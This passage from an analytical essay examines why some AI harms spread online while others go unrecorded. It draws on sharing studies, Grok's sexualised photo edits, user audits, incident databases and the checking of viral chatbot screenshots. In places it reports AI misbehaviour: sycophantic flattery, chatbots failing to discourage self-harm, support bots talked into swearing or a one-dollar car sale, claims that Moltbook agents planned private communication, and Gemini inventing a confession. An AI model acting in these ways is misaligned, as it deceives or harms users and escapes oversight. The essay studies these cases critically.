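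*What Makes Online Content Viral?* (Berger and Milkman, 2011), the best-known study, tracked all 6,956 articles that appeared on the *New York Times* home page over three months in 2008. About 20% made the paper's list of most e-mailed articles. Raters who did not know the hypotheses scored a random 2,566 articles for how much anger, anxiety, awe, sadness and surprise they evoked. Berger and Milkman then estimated how each quality changed an article's chance of making the list, controlling for its position on the home page, its length, its author's fame and other factors.

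A New York Times article that evoked one standard deviation more anger than average was 34% more likely to make the paper's most-emailed list. The increase was 30% for awe, 21% for anxiety and 14% for surprise, while sadness reduced the chance by 16%. Berger and Milkman attribute this to arousal. Anger and anxiety agitate people and prompt them to act, whereas sadness makes them passive. If this carries over to AI, a post about a chatbot that insults a customer is more likely to spread than one about a chatbot whose lonely user has slowly stopped seeing friends, even if the second harm is far worse.

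Two other results from the same study fit the list less well. Positive articles were more likely to be widely shared than negative ones overall, and AI harms are bad news. Practical value raised an article's chance of being widely shared by 30%, as much as awe did. A dull but useful warning ("check any dose this chatbot gives you") might spread without making anyone laugh or get angry, so the list of seven properties is probably incomplete.

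Berger and Milkman also ran small experiments, which are better evidence of cause. They gave 45 people one of two accounts of a band whose guitars were damaged on a United Airlines flight. In one, the baggage handlers seemed not to care and United would not pay. In the other, the handlers had dropped the guitars and United was willing to help. On a seven-point scale, readers rated their likelihood of sharing the first account at 5.71 and the second at 3.37. In a similar experiment, 49 people were more willing to share a story about a sausage brand when its new spokesman was a rabbi than when he was a farmer (3.97 against 2.92). These are stated intentions from very small groups. Still, the guitar story is close to a typical complaint about an AI company, and the difference in ratings came largely from how the company behaved.

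People who post AI failures often add a moral complaint, and researchers have long disputed whether moral language helps posts spread. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words, such as "hate", that appear in both a dictionary of moral terms and a dictionary of emotional ones. Each extra word of this kind was associated with about 20% more retweets, after adjusting for factors such as the author's follower count. The increases multiply, so three such words would be associated with about 73% more (1.2³ ≈ 1.73). Sad language was associated with less sharing. Angry language was associated with more sharing on climate change but less on same-sex marriage, where most of the tweets were celebratory.

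Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced the finding that moral-emotional words predict more sharing on the original data, then tested it on six other collections of tweets. The words predicted more sharing in only two, those about COVID-19 and the Mueller report. With the original statistical controls, only the Mueller tweets still showed the effect. The researchers also tested a deliberately silly theory, that tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. The letters predicted more sharing in four of the six collections, and in five they predicted it better than a count of moral-emotional words alone.

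Burton and colleagues argued that in very large, messy collections of tweets almost any count, even of the letter Z, will correlate with sharing, so a correlation is weak evidence of why people share. Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) replied in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* with a preregistered replication on 849,266 messages, in which each moral-emotional word was associated with a 15% increase in sharing. Pooling 27 studies from five laboratories gave about 12%. The association therefore looks real but smaller than the original 20%.

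More correlations cannot answer an objection about causes, however many messages they cover. Experiments are better evidence, and Brady and Van Bavel (2025) conclude from a set of them that moral-emotional wording does make people more willing to share a message. Being willing to share in an experiment is not the same as actually reposting, but the experiments and the pooled correlations point in the same direction.

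There is much stronger evidence that negative wording has a causal effect, though on clicks, not shares. The website Upworthy used to write several headlines for each story and show them to visitors at random. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed the 12,448 of 22,743 archived experiments that met its criteria. Each negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3% in relative terms, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. At the average click rate of 1.39%, one extra negative word would bring it to about 1.42%.

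This can be true even though readers of the *New York Times* preferred to e-mail positive articles, because other people see what a reader forwards but not what they click. Berger and Milkman suggest that people like to be known for sharing cheerful news. If so, more people may read a story about an AI failure than forward it, and those who do forward it will favour a version that makes them look funny or principled.

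Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranked feed was angrier than the newest-first feed, and also sadder, by 0.22 standard deviations. The second result doesn't fit well with the idea that sadness makes posts spread less. One possible explanation is that Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would linger on a tweet for two minutes. People may read a sad story to the end without sharing it, so a feed can show a sad post to more people even if few of them pass it on.

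### Blame, politics and reputation

If blame helps posts spread, it should matter whether there is a person to blame. Li, Wang and Cao (2025), in *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, studied 189,872 posts on the Chinese platform Weibo about 105 controversial events. In events about the conduct of individual officials, such as police officers, each additional moral-emotional word per 100 characters was associated with about 34% more reposts. In disputes over education policy, where people blame rules and institutions, the increase was only about 4%.

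The two sets of events differ in more than who is to blame, and the researchers acknowledge that Weibo's moderators may limit posts that criticise the system. The gap may therefore overstate the effect of blame. As a target of blame, a company falls somewhere between a police officer and a policy. Grok is probably closer to the officer, because it has a famous owner who posts about it daily. A hiring system assembled by several obscure suppliers is closer to the policy, so complaints about it may also struggle to spread.

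The evidence that political quarrels help posts spread is more direct. In *Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media*, Hedrih (2025) reports an analysis of nearly 3 million Facebook and Twitter posts by news outlets and members of the US Congress. People shared posts about the opposing political group about twice as often as posts about their own. In the 2017 study of tweets, moral-emotional words increased sharing more among people on the same side as the tweet's author than among opponents, at least for gun control and climate change.

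These results fit the Gemini episode, in which X users, a conservative newspaper and House Republicans shared the same pictures. They also suggest that a political AI failure can be widely seen on one side of politics and barely noticed on the other. People who rely on their feeds to learn about chatbots' faults may hear mostly about the ones their friends object to.

Brady and Van Bavel found that people who share moral-emotional messages look more committed to their own political side, though less open-minded. Posting an outrageous chatbot reply can therefore improve the poster's standing. The studies did not measure what people lose by admitting that a chatbot fooled them, or that they can no longer get through an evening without one. The case that shame keeps such people silent is strong, but it rests on common sense.

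There is little evidence that brevity makes a harm easier to share. Longer *New York Times* articles were more likely to reach the most e-mailed list, and Upworthy's longer headlines got more clicks. Simpler wording helped Upworthy's headlines slightly, and moral-emotional words helped climate tweets more when they included a picture or video. These two findings are almost the only support for "fits in one image" and "needs no background", although the texts studied were already short or professionally edited, unlike a three-month conversation. No study here tested whether harms spread more easily when others can reproduce them, so the evidence for that comes from cases such as Gemini and the American Express chatbot.

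### Grok's edits of women's photographs

The effects of these properties are easier to see in a harm that happens both in public and in private. One such case involved Grok and came less than six months after the "MechaHitler" posts.

On 29 December 2025, according to the news site Newswav, X users gained a feature for altering real photographs, which they could use to undress people or put them in sexual positions. This took very little effort, and a report on LexisNexis gives "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes" as typical requests. Grok posted the results as public replies on X. Several countries banned Grok, and regulators and victims protested. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added further restrictions on 14 January.

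Grok's altered pictures were easy to share because the evidence was public and needed no explanation. If a woman posted a holiday photograph and a stranger replied asking Grok to alter it, the original, the request and the result all appeared in one place, where anyone could see them. The pictures also made people angry, and they came from xAI, Elon Musk's company. Anyone with an account could make the same kind of request, so new examples kept appearing.

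The public setting also let people other than the victim report the harm. Having to post an altered picture of oneself to complain about it is dreadful. On X the woman did not have to, because a stranger who saw the exchange could describe it, link to it or give it to a reporter. The evidence reached the public even though shame may have silenced many of the victims.

Now suppose that the same stranger uploads the photograph to a private app. The app returns the picture to the stranger, who is unlikely to report it, and nothing appears in public for other people to come across. The woman gets no notification and may never find out. If the picture later reaches her classmates or colleagues, she learns that it exists but not which app made it, so she cannot say which company is to blame. She must then either stay silent or draw attention to an image that she wants nobody to see.

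The public version is more harmful because it also humiliates a woman in front of her own followers, so the public pictures deserved a great deal of attention. But the private version can also do lasting damage, and it is nearly invisible. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the standalone Grok app reportedly still undressed real people in photographs after the restrictions of 14 January. If that is right, xAI fixed the version that everyone could see and left a less visible one in place. Public pressure is the most likely reason, though X and the app are separate products and xAI may have got to one before the other.

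Outrage may not fully explain the spread. In the Weibo posts that Li and colleagues studied, moral-emotional words were associated with about 16% fewer reposts when the subject was gender-based violence, though posts about fear were an exception. Weibo and X are different platforms with different moderation, but the result is a reason not to assume that angrier wording always helps. This story also had an unusual advantage on X, because Grok kept posting the evidence publicly in its replies whether or not anyone reshared a complaint.

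### How outsiders counted the images

Because Grok's replies were public, two outside groups were able to draw a sample from everything it had posted and estimate how common the harm was, which screenshots don't allow.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made on X over 11 days from 29 December. With the help of AI software, it classified 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised images of adults or children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The same share of all 4.6 million would be about 3 million. The sample included 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, from which the CCDH estimated a total of more than 23,000.

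The New York Times (2026) analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. It used one AI model to find images containing women and another to decide whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Decoder reports the result as at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. That is more than three times the number of images the newspaper analysed, so it too must be an extrapolation.

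The totals differ partly because the CCDH counted over more days and included men and children. Sampling error is small for the CCDH's main figure, which is based on a sample of 20,000 images, but it matters more for the images of children. The sample contained only 101 of these, so sampling error alone could put the true total anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. Classification errors could be larger. If one in ten of the images that the CCDH called sexualised were mislabelled, its total would fall by 300,000, to about 2.7 million.

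Both groups counted pictures rather than victims. One woman might appear in hundreds of them, and a picture does not show whether she agreed to the edit, or even whether she exists. The 65% is also a share of the images Grok made on X, not of its users or conversations. Even so, these numbers are far better than any that could come from a collection of viral posts. Only the company that runs a private app could do the same count for it, because outsiders have no set of images to sample from.

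### Eight harms compared

The same reasoning applies to harms that don't involve images. The table at the end of this section rates eight of them on the seven properties. The ratings are the author's judgement of a typical case, and nobody has measured them. A low rating does not show that a harm is rare or mild, or that it is common.

"Absurd advice" includes things like a recipe with an inedible ingredient. "Excessive agreement", also called sycophancy, is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when this is inaccurate or against their interests, for instance by praising a hopeless business plan. "Emotional dependence" means relying on a chatbot for company and withdrawing from people as a result. "Loss of skill" means getting worse at a task because the software always does it.

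Some ratings could reasonably be reversed. A single reply rarely proves political slant, because the reader also needs to see how the chatbot treats the other side. Two screenshots side by side are usually enough to show it, and anyone can make them, so political slant still rates highly. Sharing an invented citation embarrasses a lawyer who put it in a court filing but makes a reader who caught it look sharp. The screenshot also doesn't show that the source is missing, so somebody has to look for it.

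Biased ranking of job applicants has the widest gap between how well proof would spread and how easily an applicant could get it. Discrimination is a live political issue, so proof that a well-known employer's software marked down one group would probably spread very well. But a rejected applicant sees only their own rejection and cannot run the ranking again under a different name. This harm is more likely to reach the public through an audit or a lawsuit, and it may then go viral as a news story.

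Excessive agreement by an AI is easy to capture, because anyone can present a terrible idea and screenshot the praise. But the examples that spread are usually comic ones in which nobody was harmed. A screenshot doesn't show the damage to someone who left a job after weeks of encouragement, and that person may not want to talk about it. People can therefore be familiar with excessive agreement and still have little idea of how much harm it does.

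Emotional dependence rates poorly on almost every point. The conversations may be months long and contain nothing objectionable, users have reason to hide them, and the story is more sad than infuriating. It gets a "partly" for politics because the effect of chatbots on children is a public concern, and another for blame because it is easy to name the company but harder to say what it did wrong. Loss of skill rates even lower. Every answer the software gave may have been correct, so there is no bad output to capture, and the user may not notice the loss until the software is unavailable.

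Adding up the "yes" ratings in a row would be a mistake, because the probabilities behind them multiply. A biased ranking that scored half as many points as a slur would be less than half as visible if hardly any applicant could capture it.

| Harm | Fits in one image | Needs no background | Surprises, angers or amuses | Famous company to blame | Others can repeat it | Live political quarrel | Does not shame the poster |
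|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slur** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| **Absurd advice** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| **Political slant** | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Invented citation** | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| **Biased ranking of job applicants** | No | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| **Excessive agreement** | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
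| **Emotional dependence** | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| **Loss of skill** | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

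## Whose experiences of AI harm get seen?

Two people can suffer the same harm from the same system and have very different chances of making it public. In August 2026 Australia's national broadcaster, the ABC, reported that an AI scribe (software that writes up medical appointments) had put a false claim of illegal drug use into patient Rebecca Green's record. A plausible false entry in a file is easy to miss, but this one reached the news and then the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms. Green learned of the error and could describe it to a national broadcaster in English. A patient who can't read the language of their record, or who lives where no reporter covers such stories, could suffer the same error without anyone hearing of it.

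### What it takes to be heard

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, argue that public records of AI harm contain too many dramatic events reported in English and too few slow, diffuse ones. They cite earlier work rather than measuring the gap, so its size is uncertain. The Yuanbao case fits this pattern, since English-language readers learned of Jianghan's complaint only because journalists translated it. Complaints made in English can also be missed. Deepa Gupta complained about Sydney in English from India, where Microsoft was testing the chatbot without publicity, and the press took no notice until the following February.

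Whether a complaint gets seen also depends on where people post it. Some YouTube creators who believed the company's software was stopping LGBTQ videos from earning money complained on Twitter after failing to get a response. Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, point out that many systems give users no way to talk to one another, so complaints about them collect on social media. People who don't use the platform that reporters watch are at a disadvantage. Researchers add to the imbalance by studying the platforms whose data they can get, which is partly why Li and colleagues chose Twitter.

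People's experiences of AI harm are much more likely to be seen if they have many followers. In November 2019 David Heinemeier Hansson, a well-known programmer, tweeted that Apple's new credit card had given him a limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak described a similar experience, and within two days New York's financial regulator said it would investigate.

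Portrait AI was a phone app that redrew people's photographs as 18th-century European paintings. Its Android version had more than a million installations. From May 2020, users complained on Twitter that it turned people of colour white. When Li and colleagues wrote about the app, the developer had still not fixed the fault. It had only added an apology to the app's description, admitting that the training pictures were mostly of Europeans.

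Fame may not explain the whole difference. Portrait AI seems to have had a single developer, who may have lacked the means to fix it, while banks answer to regulators. But the outcomes did not match the strength of the complaints. Portrait AI's developer admitted the problem and apologized. Hansson's disputed complaint got an official investigation, and about a year and a half after his tweets, the regulator found no illegal discrimination against women and blamed poor management of the card's launch. Liz O'Sullivan, writing in TechCrunch, thought the regulator's methods fell far short of a modern audit.

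Technical skill matters most when one output proves little and somebody has to devise a test, but when the evidence is a private conversation, what users risk by sharing it matters more. Mengesha and colleagues looked for recorded cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. Apart from general articles about the problem, most of the matching entries in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents were reports of people who had physically harmed themselves, or of the lawsuits that followed. Conversations that went badly but ended without an injury hardly appear, and users had strong reasons to keep them private.

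### What users notice that experts miss

Users can make up for some of these disadvantages by working together. In everyday auditing, users notice, test and discuss a system's harmful behaviour as they use it. Hong Shen, Alicia DeVos and others developed the idea from cases in which users had found faults that professional testers had missed. One reason is that expert audits are "necessarily limited to the hypotheses that experts think to test" (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, *End-User Audits*, 2022).

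DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, watched 23 people look for bias in Google Images. The researchers first set searches whose results they already considered biased, such as "wedding". Participants usually spotted the expected problem, and many also noticed that the wedding pictures left out disabled people. Over the next two weeks, 22 of them kept diaries and submitted 160 reports of possible harm from online systems of any kind. They came across 74 during ordinary use and found the other 86 by searching. One participant searched for "person with disability" and got mostly pictures of canes and wheelchairs, so people with less visible disabilities were missing.

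Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WeAudit*, built a website for this kind of testing, and 45 students used it to examine the image generator Stable Diffusion. The students' own lives strongly influenced where they looked and what they saw. One student from Pakistan thought the pictures for "Pakistani people" looked fine until a side-by-side comparison showed that the pictures for "Indian people" were of much better quality. An expert could have made the same comparison but would have had less reason to think of it.

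The best evidence that users add to what experts know comes from an audit of Perspective API, a widely used program that scores how toxic a text is. Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, reports that laypeople using a tool from Lam's team found the problems that experts had already identified and some that nobody had flagged.

These studies show what people can do when researchers ask them, and usually pay them, to look for bias, but not how often people do it unprompted. In an early trial of the WeAudit project, most of the eleven participants did not draw on their own experiences until the researchers told them to.

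### How a group builds a case

On 18 September 2020, doctoral student Colin Madland noticed that Twitter's automatic cropping kept showing his face instead of a Black colleague's in the same picture. One photograph is weak evidence, since lighting or background could explain the choice. Other users then put Barack Obama and the white senator Mitch McConnell at opposite ends of a tall image, so that the crop could show only one of them. The software chose McConnell whichever man was at the top. Many people repeated the test with other faces. Sharing a method in this way can help people test software even if they might never have thought of the method themselves.

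Twitter apologised and explained that its cropping software predicted where people would look. In May 2021 it removed the automatic cropping, and later held a public competition to find further biases in the code.

Li and colleagues analysed 17,984 tweets about this case and three others, the Apple Card, Portrait AI and ImageNet Roulette (an art project that exposed offensive labels in a set of training images). They sorted the tweets into five roles: proposing explanations, collecting evidence, passing the news on, giving social or technical context, and reacting emotionally. The great majority of participants tweeted only once. Li and colleagues concluded that passing the news on and reacting emotionally seemed especially important for getting companies and authorities to respond.

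If Li and colleagues are right, good evidence is not enough to protect people without an audience. Their study can't fully establish this, because they deliberately chose high-profile cases. Other users may have gathered evidence just as carefully but reached only a small group of readers, and their cases would show how much an audience matters.

### Where everyday auditing fails

Groups of users also overlook some harms. The students who used WeAudit attached 205 labels to their reports to show which groups a harm affected, and race and gender accounted for 69% of them. Nobody reported a harm that involved both income and age, or both education and disability. The site showed users which topics others had neglected, and 12 of the 45 said this nudged them towards those topics, but the gap in coverage remained large. Students who viewed more of the ready-made examples reported harms at a higher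 rate, but often submitted close variations on the examples.

Recruitment creates another gap. Nobody who volunteered for the DeVos study described themselves as very conservative, and about half as many men as women took part, although the researchers invited every man who filled in the form. People volunteer for an audit when the subject matters to them. Such a panel might well have missed the complaint about Gemini's images, which came largely from conservatives.

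Checking reports by majority opinion can also silence the people the audit is meant to help. Deng and colleagues asked 84 online workers whether they understood why each reported output was harmful, and on average about 80% did. But in a small number of cases, most of the workers did not understand a harm that was clear to every member of the research team. Deng and colleagues suspect that these reports came from members of marginalised groups not represented among the workers. They did not test this, but it is plausible, and the problem would be worse on a social media feed, where a post that most readers don't understand gets few reactions and nobody checks why.

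DeVos and colleagues counted only 77 of the 160 diary reports as describing something both harmful and caused by an algorithm. Everyday auditing also needs users who can see the outputs and try again, which a rejected job applicant cannot do.

*Who Does What in AI Auditing* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer kind of tool, in which AI agents suggest tests, point out possible failures and draft the report, and another agent combines many users' findings for the company's staff. This could help people with less technical skill, and their reports would not need to go viral to reach someone who can act. But if the AI suggests the tests, users may start to follow its suggestions and lose the advantage of their own experience.

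### When the platform belongs to the developer

A company that owns both an AI system and a social media platform has a conflict of interest, because it controls how far complaints about its own product spread. The clearest example is xAI, which owns X, the platform that hosts both Grok's replies and the complaints about them.

xAI was right to delete antisemitic posts by Grok in 2025, but in doing so it also removed evidence that outsiders could have counted, and the company that made the mistake decided what went. The February 2025 instruction about sources that named Musk or Trump shows that somebody at the company altered a product in a way that protected its owner, though it concerned the chatbot and not the feed.

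X may also rank complaints about Grok lower or show them to fewer people, but the code it has published is too incomplete to confirm this or rule it out. Grok's failures spread very widely on X, and xAI thanked users for pointing them out, which counts against heavy suppression. But nobody outside X can see the complaints that did not spread. A fair test would compare how far similar complaints about Grok and a rival chatbot spread on X when the people posting them have similar followings.

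A company that owns a platform does not always bury criticism of its own products there. In the cropping case, users criticised Twitter's cropping software on Twitter, and the company removed the software. The company had different owners then, and the software was a minor feature, so the case is only mildly reassuring about Grok.

People can also complain on another company's platform, as the YouTube creators did. Jianghan posted about Yuanbao on RedNote rather than Tencent's own WeChat. This works less well for Grok, because a link to a reply on X stops working when the reply is deleted, and readers then have to trust a screenshot.

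### How the skew enters the record

Researchers and policymakers often rely on incident databases, which collect reports of AI harms from public sources. Many of the inequalities described above carry over into them. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters that a harm must pass to get into a database:

1. **Detection:** the harm happens and somebody could detect it.
2. **Attribution:** somebody recognises it as a failure of AI.
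3. **Recording:** somebody makes a record, and the record survives.
4. **Disclosure and reporting:** the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. **Capture:** the database picks up the report.
6. **Scope:** the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that biases at these six filters multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one victim's case has a 90% chance of passing each filter and another's has a 50% chance. The first has about a 53% chance of entering the database and the second about 1.6%, a 34-fold difference, even though the gap at each filter is less than twofold. The multiplication is just arithmetic, but the claim that the same people are at a disadvantage at several filters needs evidence, and Mengesha and colleagues give examples but no measurements.

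In their example of an incident with a high chance of inclusion, which resembles the Sydney episode, an American chatbot produces a shocking output that goes viral, and the company makes a public statement. A fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates also has a high chance. The chance is moderate for algorithmic bias cases that people pursue in court, harms that academic surveys uncover, and incidents linked to terrorism that governments keep quiet.

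One hypothetical harm with a low chance of being seen involves a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No victim can afford to challenge it, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the system before anyone identifies the pattern. Hansson's complaint was also about credit, but it got a regulator's attention in two days.

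The AI Incident Database relies on people to send in reports, mostly news articles. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions. Of the submissions, 4,932 (84%) came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors read about an incident and then submit the article. Some search actively, and some use translation software to cover sources in other languages. Human editors then decide what counts as an incident. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what roughly 120 people happen to read.

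The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger, automated monitor that uses language models to pick out AI incidents from a news service's groups of related articles. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm. It may count articles about the same event as separate incidents if they appear more than four days apart, and some entries are general articles about a trend. The sixfold difference in the number of incidents probably reflects these methods more than any difference in what the two are meant to record.

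Some entries in these databases did not begin as viral posts. Of the five newest reports on the AI Incident Database's front page in mid-September 2026, four concerned police or court cases, and the fifth was Rebecca Green's. One of the five was in German, and another was an American news story from October 2022, added almost four years later. Five entries are too few to show much about the whole collection, but they suggest that a police file can help get a harm recorded, much as a viral post can.

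### Why the counts mislead

A raw count of incidents mixes three things:

recorded incidents = scale of use × rate of harm × chance that a harm is recorded

Suppose a chatbot harms 1 in 10,000 of its 10 million users in one country, and 1 in 100 of those harms enters a database. The database shows 10 incidents. In another country the chatbot harms 1 in 2,000 of its 2 million users, but only 1 harm in 1,000 is recorded, so the database shows one. Each country had 1,000 harms, and users in the second were five times as likely to suffer one. (These numbers are invented too.)

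Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the three for American users who talked to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They counted a harm whenever the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Matching entries in the AI Incident Database** | 2 | 12 |
| **Matching entries in the OECD monitor** | 8 | 77 |
| **Individual cases in the OECD monitor, without duplicates and general articles** | 1 | 3 |
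| **Estimated conversations in which users sought support** | 4 million | 12 million |
| **Estimated conversations in which the chatbot responded harmfully** | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| **Share of those conversations with a harmful response** | 60% | 33% |

The estimated rate of harmful chatbot responses fell by almost half in 2025, but the estimated total rose because three times as many people were having these conversations. Someone looking only at the entries would conclude that chatbots had become much more dangerous. A single entry can also cover one death or many thousands of conversations. For example, one of the 12 in the AI Incident Database covers OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

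The estimates are rough. They apply OpenAI's figures for its own products to every chatbot, although OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the period. Mengesha and colleagues' simulation gave only a 59% chance that use was growing while the rate of harm was falling. Still, the estimates rest on OpenAI's figures for how many users showed signs of suicidal planning and how often its models responded badly, which nobody could have worked out from viral posts.

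They recommend comparing trends instead of totals, since a bias that stays the same from year to year cancels out. Viral cases give reason to doubt that the bias stays the same, because reporters probably look for similar cases after a famous one, which makes such harms more likely to be recorded. In the OECD monitor, matching entries on self-harm rose almost tenfold between 2024 and 2025, while the number of individual cases behind them rose from one to three.

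## What does a viral screenshot prove?

A reader who sees a screenshot of a terrible AI reply needs to know whether the system really produced it and how often it produces similar replies. Answering one question does little to answer the other. Roose's conversation with Sydney was real, but readers never learned what share of long chats turned hostile, and a forged screenshot can show a fault that the system really has.

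### Forged answers from Google

In May 2024 Google gave all its US users AI Overviews, summaries that a language model writes in response to a search. Within a week people were sharing bad advice from them, such as to put glue on pizza and to eat one rock a day.

Liz Reid, a Google vice president, replied on 30 May in Google's *AI Overviews*. She admitted that some of the odd results were real. Almost nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and few serious web pages addressed the question. A satirical piece did, and a geological software company had republished it, so the overview repeated a joke as advice. She traced the glue advice to discussion forums.

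Reid also wrote that people had shared a "very large number" of faked screenshots. Some were plainly silly. Others seemed to show Google giving dangerous answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression, and Reid wrote that those overviews had never appeared. Google had an obvious interest in denying them, and she didn't explain how it had determined that they were fake. But her denial is easier to believe because she had confirmed that the embarrassing overviews about rocks and glue were real.

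Press reports both understated and overstated the problem of fakes that Reid described. Quartz quoted her on fakes, but the same article listed an overview that told a depressed user to jump off the Golden Gate Bridge among the tool's viral responses. The Decoder's *Google admits flaws in its "AI overviews"* reported that Google had called most of the shared screenshots fake. Reid referred to a very large number of fakes but gave no count, and they could still be a minority.

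She encouraged anyone who saw such a screenshot to run the search themselves. This advice was good on the day a screenshot appeared but much weaker a week later, because Google was removing bad overviews and changing which searches triggered overviews. A reader who repeated the search and found nothing wrong could not tell whether somebody had forged the screenshot or Google had fixed the fault.

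### Genuine pictures that mislead

An unedited screenshot of a chatbot's last reply can still hide the reason for that reply. The user may have spent the previous twenty messages asking the chatbot to play a villain. They may also have told it to be rude in their custom instructions, which are saved preferences that the chatbot applies to every conversation.

Sometimes the user provokes the output and admits it. In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the delivery firm DPD, got its support chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how bad DPD was. In his post, he said he had asked for the poem. A month earlier, a man told a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to agree with everything he said and got it to accept one dollar for a $76,000 car, as Fast Company recounts. The dealership did not honour the deal. Both exchanges exposed a real weakness, since a company should not run a chatbot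 that anyone can talk into such behaviour. But the Chevrolet exchange is not evidence that the bot offered one-dollar cars to customers who simply asked the price.

A screenshot may also show text that no AI wrote. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), drew international headlines in early 2026 over posts in which agents seemed to be planning private communication. Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* quotes Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, who looked into the three most viral screenshots. He traced two to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps and found that the third showed a post that did not exist.

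The two genuine posts are harder to judge, because checking that they were on the site would not have shown whether a human was behind them. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), anyone with an API key (a password that lets software use a service) could post as any registered agent. The preprint also examined six viral phenomena on the site and, in the passage that Complex quotes, traced none to a clearly autonomous agent. Three led to accounts whose irregular posting times suggested human intervention, one showed mixed patterns, and two had too little history to classify. Fortune (2026) points out that even a post written by software may simply reflect what a user prompted the bot to write.

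Google itself once presented human writing as a chatbot's. Its advert for the February 2025 Super Bowl showed Gemini writing that Gouda accounts for 50 to 60 percent of the world's cheese consumption, and critics took the false figure for an AI error. But the same text had been on the featured cheese shop's website since at least 2020, years before Gemini existed, according to Android Central's *Google's incorrect Gemini response was actually faked entirely for Super Bowl ad*. The false figure was therefore not evidence of how often Gemini gets facts wrong.

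Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a reply that a model did write. In a screenshot that spread in March 2026, Anthropic's chatbot Claude was asked for its darkest secret and replied that less obedient versions of itself are "killed" during training. NDTV's *Every Night They Kill Versions Of Me* noted that no major news organisation had verified the image, though similar prompts had reportedly produced similar replies. The text is therefore probably authentic, but it doesn't show that Claude remembers its training or fears anything, because a request for a dark secret invites a dramatic answer.

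### What each check can settle

Some chatbot services let users create a share link, a web address on the service's own site that displays a saved conversation. A share link is much harder to fake than a screenshot, and it shows the earlier messages. It may not show the user's custom instructions or anything the chatbot has stored from previous conversations. Many customer service bots don't offer share links, and a user or company can delete a link.

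Anyone with access to the system can also repeat the prompt. If the bad reply comes back, the system can produce it, and it hardly matters whether the original screenshot was genuine. People reproduced Gemini's historical images this way. In May 2026 people shared screenshots of AI Overviews miscounting letters, including one that found an "f" in "Google". *Google’s AI may be smart enough to write code, but spelling?* (Divya, 2026) reported that Google had acknowledged the problem and was working on a fix. Companies rarely admit to faults that don't exist, so such an admission is strong evidence that the problem was real.

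Failing to reproduce a reply is much weaker evidence, since chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. If a prompt draws an insult once in 100 tries, a sceptic who runs it 20 times has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of seeing no insult. It would take about 300 runs without an insult to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100, and about 30 million to be equally confident that it was below 1 in 10 million. The company may also have changed the model since the original conversation, or the original may have depended on custom instructions that the sceptic doesn't have.

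In 2026, an X user named Lakshya posted screenshots in which he repeatedly asked Gemini why KFC was called KFC. The replies became shorter and more dramatic, and after he mentioned ChatGPT, one included a remark about finding him. The post passed 14.7 million views. Google has not commented, according to Business Today, which tested Gemini by asking whether it could make such a threat, even as a joke. Gemini's answer to that question doesn't show whether it made the threat in Lakshya's conversation.

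Gemini's replies described the screenshots as a staged meme, citing the creator's watermark, the scripted punchlines and the lack of verification. Business Today rightly warned that these denials proved nothing. A chatbot has no record of other people's conversations, and it can generate a confident denial as easily as a confident threat. Geo.tv's *All hail to Cockroaches!* (2026) describes a test in which a reporter pressed Google's AI about a missing link to a post on X. It eventually wrote that it had fabricated the entire news story behind the post, although the events had happened. Putting Lakshya's questions to Gemini a few hundred times, in the same order, would have been a more useful test. Until somebody does that or produces the original conversation, the exchange, which has been viewed nearly 15 million times, remains unverified.

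The company's logs can provide the best check on a screenshot. They should contain the full conversation and its settings, and the company can search them for similar replies to other users. But outsiders usually see only the company's summary. When Tencent reported from its logs that Jianghan had not provoked Yuanbao, the finding was credible because it embarrassed the company. There is more reason for caution when a company reports that it found no problem.

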